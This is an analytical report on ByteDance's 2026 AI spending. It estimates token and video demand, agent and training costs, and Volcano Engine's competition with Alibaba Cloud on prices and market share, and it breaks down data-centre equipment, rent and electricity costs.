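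Tan credited the growth in token use early in 2026 mainly to AI video and agents, but the sales figures don't support this for video. KrASIA's *ByteDance raises Volcano Engine’s MaaS revenue target on Seedance 2.0 growth* (2026) puts Seedance 2.0's revenue at over 1 billion yuan a month. At list prices of 28 to 46 yuan per million tokens, that is about 0.7 to 1.2 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 1% of the total in March. Discounts would raise the number, and so would the clips people make in ByteDance's own apps, but video would still be a small part of the total. Video takes up a larger share of the chips than of the tokens, because each video token takes more computing to produce than most text tokens.

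LatePost reported that Seedance's monthly revenue almost covered Doubao's computing cost, which implies that Doubao costs a little over 1 billion yuan a month to run. Serving Seedance's customers would add about 300 million yuan a month. The total is roughly 16 billion yuan a year, close to the yearly depreciation on 85 billion yuan of chips that last five years. On these figures, the consumer app and paid video alone would use about as much computing as one year's chip budget provides, although the monthly costs also include expenses such as electricity.

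### Agents

An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, for example by searching the web, opening files and checking its own results. At each step the model usually reads the whole record of the task so far. Suppose every step adds 2,000 tokens to the record. After 50 steps the record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2.55 million tokens in total. At Doubao 2.1 Pro's prices, that would cost 15 yuan without a cache, or about 3.5 yuan if the old parts of the record come from a cache. Caching makes long tasks affordable, though they still cost far more than a chat.

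In a much larger demonstration in June, Tan showed over 500 agents building a 3D model of a city together, with more than a thousand rounds of tool use, according to 李's *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍* (2026). Ordinary office tasks matter more for the budget. ByteDance launched Doubao Work, an office agent, on 25 August, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026). By 18 November it had more than 8 million daily users, according to a company figure in DoNews' *豆包工作上线三个月，DAU 已突破 800万* (2026). If each user ran one 50-step task a day, they would add about 20 trillion tokens a day, 11% of the June total, even though Doubao Work has only 4% as many daily users as the main app.

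### Recommendation systems

Douyin and TikTok also need accelerators, and the token count probably leaves out most of their computing. When someone opens Douyin, a recommendation system picks a few hundred or a few thousand candidate videos, predicts how likely the viewer is to watch, like or share each one, and shows those with the best scores. QuestMobile gives Douyin 1.03 billion monthly users. If half of them open the app on a given day and watch 100 videos each, and the system scores 200 candidates for every video shown, it computes about 10 trillion scores a day.

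Each prediction takes much less arithmetic than generating a token with a large language model, but it has to arrive within a fraction of a second. The system also needs a lot of memory, because it stores a list of numbers for every user and every video to represent the user's tastes or the video's content. Monolith, a recommendation system that ByteDance engineers described in 2022, keeps learning from new clicks while it runs, so ByteDance cannot separate training from inference as neatly as it can for Doubao.

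ByteDance has not published how many accelerators it uses for recommendations. Recommendations bring in advertising revenue directly, and the company would have to replace and upgrade these chips even if nobody used Doubao. Some of the AI budget may therefore pay for this older business.

### Training at Seed

The Seed team's plans can raise the need for chips before customers ask for anything. Cheng reports in *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race* that Zeng Yan, who heads the Seedance model, told a manager at the end of 2025 that she wanted to train a larger one with at least 200 billion parameters.

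As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training data. A language model that uses 200 billion parameters per token and learns from 20 trillion tokens would need 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and engineers might get 40% of that in practice, so 10,000 chips would need about 70 days. Those chips are 2% of the 510,000 in the middle estimate for inference, though a training run needs all of its chips in one place.

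The final training run is also only part of the cost, because researchers first test ideas on smaller models and some large runs fail. Industry insiders told LatePost that one complete training run for Seedance 2.0 would cost several hundred million yuan, an estimate based on the model's size. ByteDance spends about that much on computing for Seedance's customers in a month or two. Serving users of a successful product therefore soon costs more than the run that created it, while Seed's total computing needs depend on how many experiments it runs at once.

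### Queues, quotas and paid tiers

Doubao's users faced delays and usage limits in 2026. ByteDance began testing paid subscriptions on 1 June. 闫 (2026) reports in *豆包收费，哪来的底气？* that paying testers waited more than two minutes at busy times for the mode that carries out longer tasks. A blogger with the cheapest subscription told 路 that it covered only a few spreadsheets before she had to wait several hours. She also found that the free version sometimes stalled or broke off at peak times.

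ByteDance launched the subscriptions on 24 June at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month ($10, $29 and $74). 凤凰网财经's *一年6000块的豆包，凭什么让用户掏钱？* (2026) reports that the cheapest tier allows at least five times as much use of the office and expert modes as the free version, and that the other two allow four and ten times as much as the cheapest. Subscribers get the Doubao 2.1 Pro model, and everyone else gets 2.1 Turbo. ByteDance said the basic functions would stay free. 黄青春 adds that the cost of video generation kept even the paid video quota small.

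ByteDance would have had a reason to impose these limits even if it had plenty of spare chips, because Doubao was losing so much money. According to LatePost, Doubao earned less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of the year, against computing costs of tens of millions. The delays for paying users are better evidence of a shortage, although ByteDance may just have set aside too few chips for a new service.

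Conditions elsewhere in the industry make a real shortage more plausible. In May, 北京日报's *大模型将告别免费时代？* (2026) reported that GPU rents had risen sharply worldwide in 2026 and that memory prices were still climbing. 杜 and 罗 write that the rival assistant Kimi cut back some consumer services because it lacked computing power and gave priority to paying users.

Volcano Engine also raised its prices from one flagship model to the next. It charged 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens for Doubao 1.6, at least for shorter inputs. The prices of 2.1 Pro are about four to eight times as high. A larger and better model would explain part of that increase even without a shortage.

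Subscriptions may not limit use much, because few people seem willing to pay. In an online poll in May, 88,000 of 91,000 voters rejected the idea, though such polls attract the most annoyed people. 黄青春 cites 48.3 yuan a month as the average price Chinese users would accept for an AI service, which is less than the cheapest subscription. ByteDance has not disclosed how many subscribers it has.

### Slower growth and cheaper computing

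Some evidence from the second half of the year points to weaker demand. Doubao lost 6.1 million monthly users in May, when news of the subscriptions spread, and recovered in June, but people then used the app less. In September the average user opened Doubao 72 times and spent 132.5 minutes in it, down 6.1% and 7.8% from June, according to QuestMobile figures in 每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声？* (2026). DeepSeek's users became more active over the same months, so demand had not weakened across the whole market.

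Demand for video may also have weakened. By June, LatePost had noticed slower growth in Seedance's revenue. In September, 钛媒体's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价* reported that the market for AI-made short dramas, one of the main uses of video models, had peaked and that Seedance's prices were falling. In the first half of the year, customers had almost no bargaining power. Lower prices could attract new customers, but a supplier short of chips has little reason to cut its prices.

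Competitors were also making video with less computing. The Chinese company MiniMax published the weights of its H3 model on the day Seedance 2.5 came out, and outside developers soon found ways to run it with less memory and fewer passes. *Seedance宇宙，和它的裂痕* (黄 and 樊, 2026) reports that a version called H3 Max could make a five-second clip in under three seconds by late August. H3 did not replace Seedance for difficult work, but it suggests that the computing needed for a simple clip can fall quickly, and ByteDance's engineers can use similar methods.

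Better models also save computing by producing usable results in fewer attempts. According to 黄 and 樊, a creator who once needed ten attempts to get a usable clip could often get one on the first try with Seedance 2.0. That cuts the computing per usable clip by up to 90%, yet Seedance's use surged because many projects became worthwhile for the first time. Efficiency lowers the chip budget only if use grows by a smaller factor than computing per task falls.

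In September ByteDance was cutting Doubao's general Session team of roughly 50 people by about half, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026), which cites LatePost. LatePost had earlier described a shift of AI resources from consumer to business products. That could increase demand for chips even while people spend less time in the app, since an agent can process millions of tokens after its user has left the app.

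## Volcano Engine's competition with Alibaba Cloud

Volcano Engine is the part of ByteDance where a new server can bring in money directly, because its cloud customers pay, while most Doubao users do not. Its main rival is Alibaba Cloud, China's largest cloud company.

### How a server earns money

A cloud company can rent out servers by the hour. The customer then runs its own software and usually pays even when the machine is idle. Alternatively, the cloud company can run a model on its servers and charge per token, which the industry calls model as a service (MaaS). It then carries the risk of idle machines but keeps the gain when its engineers get more tokens from each chip.

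A chip running at DeepSeek's published rate processes about 350 million tokens a day. Renting it out around the clock at $2 an hour would bring in about 340 yuan a day. According to the market research firm IDC, companies paid 3.07 billion yuan for model services on China's public clouds in 2025 and used 1,944 trillion tokens, an average of 1.58 yuan per million. At that price, selling its tokens would have earned the chip's owner about 550 yuan a day. For 2026, IDC forecast 18.6 billion yuan from about 40,000 trillion tokens, or 0.47 yuan per million, which would reduce the income to about 160 yuan a day, about half the rent.

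These averages mix small text models with video generators, so the comparison is rough. Still, a company that sells tokens has to raise the output of each chip about as fast as prices fall, or it would earn more by renting the chip out.

Larger cloud providers gain more from running their servers efficiently. In *How ByteDance's Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China's MaaS market*, Cheng quotes Tan Dai as saying that raising server utilization by one percentage point is worth a hundred times as much across a million servers as across 10,000. The larger company can therefore afford a better engineering team. Volcano Engine also uses separate groups of chips to read questions and to write answers, because the two jobs suit different hardware. A small provider may spend more on running such a system than it saves.

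### The push of January 2026

The Financial Times story that mentioned the 85 billion yuan chip budget again in January was mainly about ByteDance's cloud business. Olcott reported that ByteDance was expanding it by hiring more salespeople and charging less than its rivals. The Cryptonomist's *Volcano Engine drives ByteDance cloud expansion in China’s AI infrastructure race* (2026) describes the aim as diversifying beyond social media.

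Volcano Engine's sales pitch combined deep discounts with custom AI agents and ByteDance's data. *ByteDance targets Alibaba cloud dominance with AI bet* (2026), on the news page of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, describes custom assistants that clients can get through HiAgent, Volcano Engine's platform for building and running agents. It also notes ByteDance's weak record in business software.

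Volcano Engine had already changed how it rewarded its sales staff. Cheng reports that model services counted several times as much as traditional cloud services in a salesperson's evaluation for the same value of sales, and that token use was a core measure of success. Such a system encourages staff to sign up heavy users even at low prices. Tan, however, says in an interview published in translation in Cheng's *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices* that the company has always put gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service) ahead of scale.

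LatePost reported that Volcano Engine was targeting more than 10 billion yuan in revenue from model services in 2026. Volcano Engine had raised that target by March, according to CnTechPost. Around the time of the company's June conference, an interviewer suggested to Tan that the new target was 15 billion yuan, and Tan confirmed an increase but not the amount. IDC's figures imply that Volcano Engine earned 1.2 to 1.4 billion yuan from model services in 2025, so even the original target required revenue to grow seven- or eightfold.

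The 15 billion yuan would also be about 80% of IDC's forecast for the whole Chinese market in 2026. Both numbers can be right, because IDC counts only China and Tan said that almost half of Seedance's business came from abroad. By November the foreign share of Seedance's revenue was 50%, according to TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026). IDC's forecast may also have been too low.

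### Alibaba Cloud's answer

In January, Osawa and Liu reported for The Information that both companies were preparing new flagship models for the Lunar New Year holiday in February. In March, Alibaba reorganised its AI businesses around a group called Token Hub. The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth* reports that management expected model services to become the cloud unit's largest product. Token use on Model Studio, Alibaba's equivalent of Volcano Engine's model service, had risen sixfold in three months.

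Two months later Alibaba set its own revenue targets. Eddie Wu, the group's chief executive, expected annualised revenue from models and applications to pass 10 billion yuan in the June quarter and 30 billion by the end of the year, according to Alibaba Cloud. Annualised revenue is the latest month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year, so for a growing business it is higher than the revenue earned over the past year. By the August results call the figure was above 16 billion, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Alibaba had beaten the first target but still had to almost double its annualised revenue in four months to reach the second.

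Alibaba also promoted its own chips. Wu said over 60% of the computing capacity from T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, already served outside customers. Business customers worried about shortages may care more about an assured supply than a small discount.

### Market shares

Volcano Engine's strongest figure is its share of tokens. IDC counted 536.7 trillion tokens on China's public clouds for the first half of 2025 and attributed 49% to Volcano Engine, 27% to Alibaba Cloud and 17% to Baidu (Yicai Global, 2025). That September, during Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in Hangzhou, Volcano Engine claimed a 46.4% share in advertisements that covered the city's airport and east railway station (KrASIA, *Who leads China’s AI cloud race?*).

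Volcano Engine's share for the whole of 2025 was 49.5%. The rise from 49.2% is too small to mean much, though Cheng writes that Volcano Engine widened its lead in the second half. Keeping its share is more impressive, since almost every Chinese cloud company entered the market and the number of tokens grew about 17-fold in a year. IDC's count leaves out Doubao, Douyin and ByteDance's other products, so the lead does not come from ByteDance's own traffic.

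Volcano Engine still ranks first in model services by revenue, with a share of over 40%. But the whole Chinese market was worth only 3.07 billion yuan in 2025, less than 8% of Alibaba Cloud's revenue in the September quarter of that year.

Alibaba leads in wider markets. Olcott cites IDC figures showing that Alibaba had 23% of the market for AI cloud services in the first half of 2025, while ByteDance had 13%. Lahiri (2026), in *ByteDance Crashes Alibaba's Cloud Party*, reports that ByteDance had only about 3% of China's cloud market as a whole. China Innovation Watch (2026) cites figures from the research firm Gartner showing that Alibaba's share of infrastructure services (rented computing, storage and networks) rose from 30.1% to 32.8% in 2025, so Volcano Engine's success with tokens had not stopped Alibaba from gaining share in that market.

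| Market in China | Period | Measured by | Volcano Engine | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on public clouds | first half of 2025 | IDC | 49.2% | 27% |
| Tokens on public clouds | 2025 | IDC | 49.5% | second place |
| Revenue from model services | 2025 | IDC | over 40% | second place |
| Revenue from AI cloud services | first half of 2025 | IDC | 13% | 23% |
| Revenue from all cloud services | not stated | relayed by Lahiri | about 3% | – |
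| Revenue from cloud infrastructure | 2025 | Gartner | – | 32.8% |
| AI services for car cockpits | first half of 2026 | IDC | 45% | second place |

The table's only 2026 market share is for a very small market. Gasgoo's *ByteDance Adds New Revenue Stream! Volcano Engine Tops AI Cockpit Rankings* (2026) puts that market at 710 million yuan for the half-year, so Volcano Engine's 45% share was worth about 320 million yuan.

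Accounts of the Financial Times story disagree about what a figure of $390 million measures. Gülen (2026), in *ByteDance targets Alibaba with aggressive AI cloud expansion*, gives it as ByteDance's AI cloud revenue for the first half of 2025, whereas Saifutdinova gives it as the size of the market. Gülen's version is much more plausible. If the whole market had been worth $390 million, Alibaba's 23% share would have been about 640 million yuan for the six months. But Alibaba's AI products earned 17.9 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026, after a year of what the company calls triple-digit growth. Because triple-digit growth is at most 999%, they earned at least 1.6 billion yuan in the same quarter of 2025.

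On Gülen's reading, ByteDance's AI cloud revenue was about 2.8 billion yuan in half a year, at least twice what IDC's figures imply it earned from model services in all of 2025. Most of Volcano Engine's AI revenue in early 2025 therefore probably came from other services, such as renting out accelerators, even while it advertised its share of tokens.

### Prices per million tokens

The price war began in May 2024, when Volcano Engine launched its model service at 0.8 yuan per million input tokens. Cheng writes that this was 99.3% below the usual industry price. Alibaba Cloud responded within a week by cutting the input price of its Qwen-Long model to 0.5 yuan. Volcano Engine still charged 0.8 yuan for input to Doubao 1.6 in 2025, and 8 yuan for output.

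List prices are a poor guide to which company is cheaper, because each sells many models and gives large customers discounts. IDC's market-share figures allow a better estimate. Volcano Engine processed 962 trillion tokens in 2025. If its share of revenue was 40% to 45%, it earned about 1.3 to 1.4 yuan per million tokens, while all other providers together earned about 1.7 to 1.9 yuan. Volcano Engine was therefore 15% to 30% cheaper on average, although part of the gap may come from customers choosing smaller models.

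Model prices rose in 2026 as agents increased demand and computing capacity ran short. The Chinese AI company Z.ai raised the price of its GLM models three times, according to Tan's interviewer. Volcano Engine said it would not follow such increases because it cared more about expanding use than short-term profit. In June, however, it launched Doubao 2.1 Pro at several times the price of Doubao 1.6.

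A customer that wants ByteDance's best model pays more than it did a year earlier, although ByteDance can launch an expensive new model without raising the price of an old one. Tan defends the change by saying that models in 2024 "were only worth that much at the time" and that better models save customers more money. Tan reckons that switching must bring a customer at least two or three times what it costs. Tan's example is an advertisement that used to cost 100 yuan per second to film and costs a few yuan per second with Seedance.

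Some prices rose, but Seedance was getting cheaper by September. Volcano Engine also continued to offer discounts. Its savings plan combines a customer's use of different models, so a company that already uses a lot of text tokens can try video generation at a lower price.

It isn't clear how much low prices help. IDC writes that price was almost always the main factor when companies chose a model provider over the past two years. But when IDC asked companies what limited their use of large models, cost came fifth, behind performance, legal compliance, the quality of answers and availability on AI platforms. A discount can win a customer from a competitor, but it won't increase use by a company that doesn't trust the model's answers.

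### What a token volume earns at list price

Volcano Engine's figure of 180 trillion tokens a day invites a simple calculation. Suppose that 78% of the tokens are input and 22% output, as in DeepSeek's figures, and that customers pay the full price of Doubao 2.1 Pro, 6 yuan for input and 30 yuan for output. The average price is then

0.78 × 6 + 0.22 × 30 = 11.3 yuan per million tokens.

At that price, 180 trillion tokens would earn about 2 billion yuan a day, or more than 700 billion yuan a year. In July, ByteDance's AI revenue was running at about $4 billion (27 billion yuan) a year, so this estimate is more than 25 times too high. The main reason is that ByteDance's own products use most of the tokens, and nobody pays a per-token price for those.

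A fairer test uses only the 962 trillion tokens that IDC attributes to Volcano Engine's customers in 2025. At Doubao 1.6's list prices and with the same mix, those tokens would cost an average of 2.4 yuan per million, or 2.3 billion yuan in total. IDC's revenue figures imply 1.2 to 1.4 billion yuan, so customers paid a little over half of the list price on average. Discounts explain some of the difference, as do lower prices for cached input and many customers' use of smaller, cheaper models.

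### Revenue in the second half of 2026

The $4 billion figure comes from the South China Morning Post. *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate* (Li, 2026) describes it as the annualised revenue of ByteDance's large-model business, and *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls it the largest that any Chinese company has publicly claimed. The figure is equivalent to 27 billion yuan a year, or about 2.3 billion a month, which fits the other evidence fairly well. Seedance was earning over 1 billion yuan a month by June, and Tan said it brought in more than half of the growth in model services.

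Alibaba's published figures are more reliable. Alibaba (2026) announced in March that its cloud revenue had grown 36% in the December quarter of 2025. Cloud revenue then grew 45% in the June quarter of 2026, to $7.1 billion, and 53% in the September quarter, to 60.97 billion yuan (about $9.1 billion). Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* reports that revenue from outside customers grew 64% in the September quarter. These figures now cover slightly more than the cloud business because Alibaba merged T-Head into the same division during the June quarter.

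ByteDance's $4 billion looks large or small depending on which of Alibaba's figures one sets it against.

| Annualised revenue | ByteDance | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Models and applications | about 27 billion yuan (July) | over 16 billion yuan (August) |
| All AI-related cloud products | not published | about 72 billion yuan (September quarter) |
| All cloud services | not published | about 244 billion yuan (September quarter) |

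ByteDance's sales of models and the applications built on them were about 70% higher than Alibaba's in the summer, if the two companies define the category in similar ways. Alibaba's larger AI figure also includes rented AI computing, which ByteDance's $4 billion figure probably leaves out. No recent total for Volcano Engine is public.

### ByteDance's chances of overtaking Alibaba

ByteDance leads in the fastest-growing part of the market. Tan estimates that demand for model services is still growing five- to tenfold every year, and expects the AI cloud market to become ten times as large as the traditional one. If that is right, Alibaba's lead in storage and ordinary servers will matter less each year. Tan has a commercial interest in this forecast, but IDC also expected revenue from model services to grow sixfold in 2026.

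Volcano Engine's customers also seem to be staying. The number that had each used more than a trillion tokens in total doubled from 100 in December to 200 in June, and Tan said almost none of the original 100 had left. In July, ByteDance transferred the sales and support staff of Lark, its workplace software, to Volcano Engine. In September, its chief executive, Liang Rubo, promised more resources for business customers, according to Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature* (2026).

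There is now a stronger case that selling tokens can bring in enough profit to build a leading cloud company. The common objection that it can't was a good argument in 2024 and 2025, when text tokens cost very little. LatePost estimates Seedance's gross margin at about 70%, and Alibaba told investors in August that its AI products earn a much higher gross margin than its cloud products on average. Those AI products include rented AI computing, so the comparison doesn't prove that tokens alone are profitable.

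ByteDance's narrow business is a bigger weakness. It depends heavily on Seedance, and another company could release a better video model. A developer can switch to another provider's model by changing a few lines of code, whereas moving a company's databases and internal systems can take months. Tan concedes that customers who use model services just to write code faster are only weakly tied to their provider, but expects switching to become harder as models become part of companies' core systems. Alibaba already sells the databases, storage and processors that agents need, so it can profit from agents even when they run on another company's model.

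ByteDance is also missing from IDC's list of leading suppliers of models that run on a customer's own machines. Government bodies and traditional companies often insist on this arrangement for security reasons. Alibaba is not on the list either, so ByteDance's absence limits its own growth more than it helps its main rival.

Both clouds are short of chips. 定焦One's *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (2026) reports that on 19 November Wu cut the forecast for Alibaba's cloud growth in the next financial year from 50% to between 30% and 45%. Alibaba's cloud division is still profitable, with a margin of 14.5% before interest, tax and amortisation in the September quarter, according to 第一财经.

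Even if ByteDance met its own targets, it would remain well behind Alibaba in total cloud revenue. Volcano Engine originally aimed for 100 billion yuan a year by 2030 and has brought the date forward twice, without announcing a new one. If it reached that target as early as 2027, it would have about a third of Alibaba's cloud revenue, assuming Alibaba grew by only 30% from its present level. Alibaba's target for 2030 is $100 billion (about 670 billion yuan) from outside customers alone. ByteDance could plausibly overtake Alibaba in AI services before then, but to become China's largest cloud company, it would have to far exceed its stated goal, or Alibaba would have to miss its own by a wide margin.

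## What the budget pays for inside China

The December plan set aside 85 billion yuan for AI processors and left 75 billion for everything else. The processors need servers, a network, a building and a lot of electricity. ByteDance buys some of these and rents others.

### The parts of an AI data centre

An AI server typically holds eight accelerators, two ordinary processors that prepare work for them, memory chips and storage drives. Fast network links let many servers train or run one model together. The data centre housing the servers supplies electricity and removes heat. Data-centre companies usually measure a centre's size by IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment, in megawatts (MW).

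ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* shows how a 400 MW site might divide its power. AI chips would use about 312 MW and ordinary processors and storage 48 MW, leaving 40 MW for cooling, networking, lighting and other needs. Costs would be divided differently, because AI chips cost far more per watt than cooling equipment.

A conventional data center connects the grid to its servers through transformers that lower the voltage, batteries that take over in a power cut, and converters that produce direct current. Tan, Ontiveros and colleagues (2026), in *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, describe a campus called Galaxy where a single solid-state transformer replaces several of these stages in one 5 MW hall. Like many sites in that cold region, Galaxy has no central chillers. Tan and colleagues put the cost of its first 120 MW at a fifth of US costs.

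### Cost per megawatt

The data-centre company VNET owns a campus in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 km from Beijing. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the campus has 221 MW of IT power and cost $8.4 billion, evidently including the chips. That is $38 million, or about 255 million yuan, per megawatt. Epoch AI infers the power from satellite images of the cooling equipment. Its cost estimate per megawatt is nearly the same at every stage of construction, so it is probably based on a standard rate rather than actual purchases.

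Chen, in *ByteDance to invest US$614 million in computing centre in China*, reports a budget of 4.5 billion yuan to build ByteDance's own campus in Datong, Shanxi province. Datacenter Dynamics' *ByteDance to develop $614m AI data center in Shanxi province, China* describes 12,604 server cabinets of 12 kilowatts each, about 151 MW in all, so the budget comes to about 30 million yuan per megawatt.

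This price can't include a full set of AI servers. A 12-kilowatt cabinet can power one machine with eight H200s, and at $20,000 per chip, the accelerators alone would cost about 15 billion yuan. A plan by GDS, another large landlord, supports the lower figure. According to DoNews' *Token之都”为什么是乌兰察布* (2026), GDS intends to invest more than 30 billion yuan in a campus of about a gigawatt (1,000 MW) in Ulanqab, also about 30 million yuan per megawatt.

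| Part | Million yuan per MW | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 135 | 53% | processors' share of the December plan |
| Memory, storage, ordinary processors and networking | 90 | 35% | the remainder |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | 30 | 12% | the Datong and GDS projects |
| Total | 255 | 100% | Epoch AI |

The split between the first two rows is the weakest part of this estimate. It assumes the December plan was divided in the same way as the cost of a single AI site, but the plan may also have covered ordinary servers for Douyin, and it leaves out most rented buildings. The Ulanqab campus also probably uses Huawei chips, which may cost more or less than Nvidia's for the same power.

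### How much computing the plan could buy

If ByteDance rented all its buildings, it would pay about 225 million yuan per megawatt for equipment, and the 160 billion yuan plan would equip about 710 MW. If it also paid for the buildings, the plan would equip about 630 MW.

An estimate based on chip prices gives a higher power figure. The processor budget could buy about 600,000 H200s, enough to fill 75,000 eight-chip servers. Nvidia's version of such a server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so these would need about 770 MW. Adding ordinary servers and storage in ChinaTalk's proportions brings the total to about 880 MW. Accelerators would then cost around 95 million yuan per megawatt, not 135 million.

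Constructing buildings for 880 MW would cost ByteDance about 26 billion yuan, leaving 49 billion of the non-processor money for memory, storage, networking and ordinary servers. If it rented every building instead, it would have 75 billion for that equipment.

### Why AI servers need so much memory

A model's parameters have to be stored in memory close to the chip's arithmetic units, because the chip reads them again for every token it generates. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 200 gigabytes, more than the 141 gigabytes of HBM on an H200. The chip also has to store intermediate results for every conversation in progress, and these grow with the length of the conversation, so agents with long task records need much more memory than short chats.

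Nvidia's eight-chip H200 server has about 1.1 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and 2 terabytes of ordinary working memory (DRAM), together roughly as much as 200 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. It also has about 30 terabytes of flash storage. Cloud companies need more DRAM and flash beyond this to store cached text.

Memory makers can't expand quickly to meet this demand because a new factory takes years to build. They can switch existing production to HBM, but a gigabyte of HBM uses roughly three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Each switch therefore leaves less memory for phones, computers and ordinary servers. The companies that make these devices bid up the price of what remains, so demand for AI accelerators can raise the cost even of servers without them.

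### How much of the May increase prices could explain

Feng's source gave no prices for the memory that helped push up the budget in May. The effect depends on how much memory was in the original plan and how far its price rose.

The 75,000 servers in the H200 example would contain 150 million gigabytes of DRAM. At an assumed $10 per gigabyte, that would cost about 10.6 billion yuan. If ByteDance spent a similar amount on flash and memory for its other servers combined, the total would be around 20 billion yuan. The table shows the extra cost of buying the same memory after different price rises.

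| Memory in the original plan | Prices rise by 50% | Prices double | Prices triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion yuan | 5 billion | 10 billion | 20 billion |
| 20 billion yuan | 10 billion | 20 billion | 40 billion |
| 30 billion yuan | 15 billion | 30 billion | 60 billion |

In the middle row, a doubling of prices accounts for half of the 40 billion yuan increase. The other half would pay for about 12.5% more equipment at the old prices, compared with the 25% growth in the budget. Prices would have to triple to account for the whole increase.

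These estimates leave out the HBM inside the accelerators, which costs ByteDance more only if chip makers raise their prices. A 10% rise in accelerator prices would add 8.5 billion yuan to the processor budget. Memory prices would explain less of the May increase if ByteDance bought some memory before prices rose, or if the December plan already allowed for higher prices. A reasonable guess is that prices explain around half of the increase, but the share could be anywhere from an eighth to all of it. Memory prices could account for only a small part of the jump to the $70 billion under discussion later that month.

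### Servers in the budget, rent outside it

When ByteDance rents space in a data centre, the landlord pays for the building, power equipment and cooling system, and ByteDance buys the servers. The servers count towards ByteDance's capex, while the landlord records the cost of the building as its own investment and charges ByteDance for years afterwards.

Neither ByteDance nor its landlords publish the rent, but the building cost allows an estimate. A landlord that spends 30 million yuan to build a megawatt of capacity and wants to recover it over ten years with a 10% annual return has to charge about 5 million yuan a year, before running costs.

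VNET's revenue puts an upper limit on the price its large customers pay per megawatt. *Vnet is said to secure data centre deal with TikTok owner ByteDance* (Cao and Cai, 2026) reports that VNET earned 1.95 billion yuan from data centres in the third quarter of 2025, when its large customers were using 582 MW. If those customers had paid all of it, the price would have been about 13 million yuan per megawatt a year. They paid less, because VNET also rents space to many small customers.

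Electricity is another yearly cost. 华尔街见闻's *草原上的“Token工厂”* (2026) gives a price of 0.33 to 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour for data centres in Ulanqab, about half the price around Beijing. For each megawatt of computing, a site there needs up to 1.2 MW in total, because cooling and power conversion also use electricity. Running 1.2 MW at full load would cost about 3.7 million yuan a year.

| Yearly cost of one megawatt in Ulanqab | Million yuan | Share |
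|---|---|---|
| Servers and network equipment, spread over five years | 45 | 84% |
| Rent | 5 | 9% |
| Electricity | 3.7 | 7% |

Chinese articles often put electricity at 60% or more of a data centre's operating costs. Those percentages leave out the chips, so they are compatible with the table. Cheap power matters a lot to a data-centre landlord, but ByteDance would gain more from a 10% discount on servers than from free electricity.

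Cao and Cai reported in March 2026 that ByteDance had ordered about 500 MW from VNET. At the estimated rate, the rent would be 2.5 billion yuan a year, or 25 billion over ten years. Filling all 500 MW with AI servers would cost about 110 billion yuan, more than two thirds of the December plan. A large lease can therefore signal equipment spending that appears in the budget a year or more later. ByteDance could fill part of the space with cheaper ordinary servers, though, since it wanted the capacity for storage as well as computing.

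### The SemiAnalysis survey

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), by the research company SemiAnalysis, has the most detailed estimate of ByteDance's rented space. SemiAnalysis counted more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, with another 20 gigawatts scheduled and 30 announced. It estimates that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the existing capacity, or about 4.8 gigawatts, and rents nearly all of it. No other company in the survey occupies as much. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu combine rented space with their own buildings, and Huawei builds almost everything itself, according to 鞭牛士's summary.

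The researchers tracked over 1,000 facilities belonging to more than 60 operators, and recorded when each building opened or was due to open. They tried to identify each building's tenants. For some leading operators, they also divided capacity among tenants according to the operator's overall customer mix. ByteDance's share is therefore partly an estimate, even if the building count is right. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data, so outsiders can't freely check it.

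Other estimates roughly support the national total. Goldman Sachs estimated 28 gigawatts for 2025, according to 华尔街见闻. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) cites a forecast by the energy research firm BloombergNEF that Chinese data centres will use 329 terawatt-hours of electricity by 2030, an increase of 151%. This implies about 131 terawatt-hours at the start of the forecast, or an average draw of 15 gigawatts, which fits a capacity of 24 gigawatts if some halls stand empty and many servers run below full power. However, Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

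Most of the 4.8 gigawatts of space must hold ordinary servers, storage and older equipment, or still be waiting for chips. Filling all of it with AI servers at 225 million yuan per megawatt would cost nearly 1.1 trillion yuan, about seven times the December plan. At the estimated rent of 5 million yuan per megawatt, ByteDance would pay about 24 billion yuan a year for the space. That equals 15% of the December plan, though most of the rent falls outside the plan. Rent per megawatt may be higher or lower in older or smaller buildings.

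### Landlords and sites

VNET is one of the few landlords whose dealings with ByteDance are visible, because its shares trade in the US. The 500 MW order equaled almost two thirds of the large-customer capacity that VNET had in service in September 2025. ByteDance has been VNET's fastest-growing corporate customer for the past two years, according to 华尔街见闻, while GDS depends mainly on Alibaba. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as the user and chip owner at VNET's Ulanqab campus but marks both entries as speculative.

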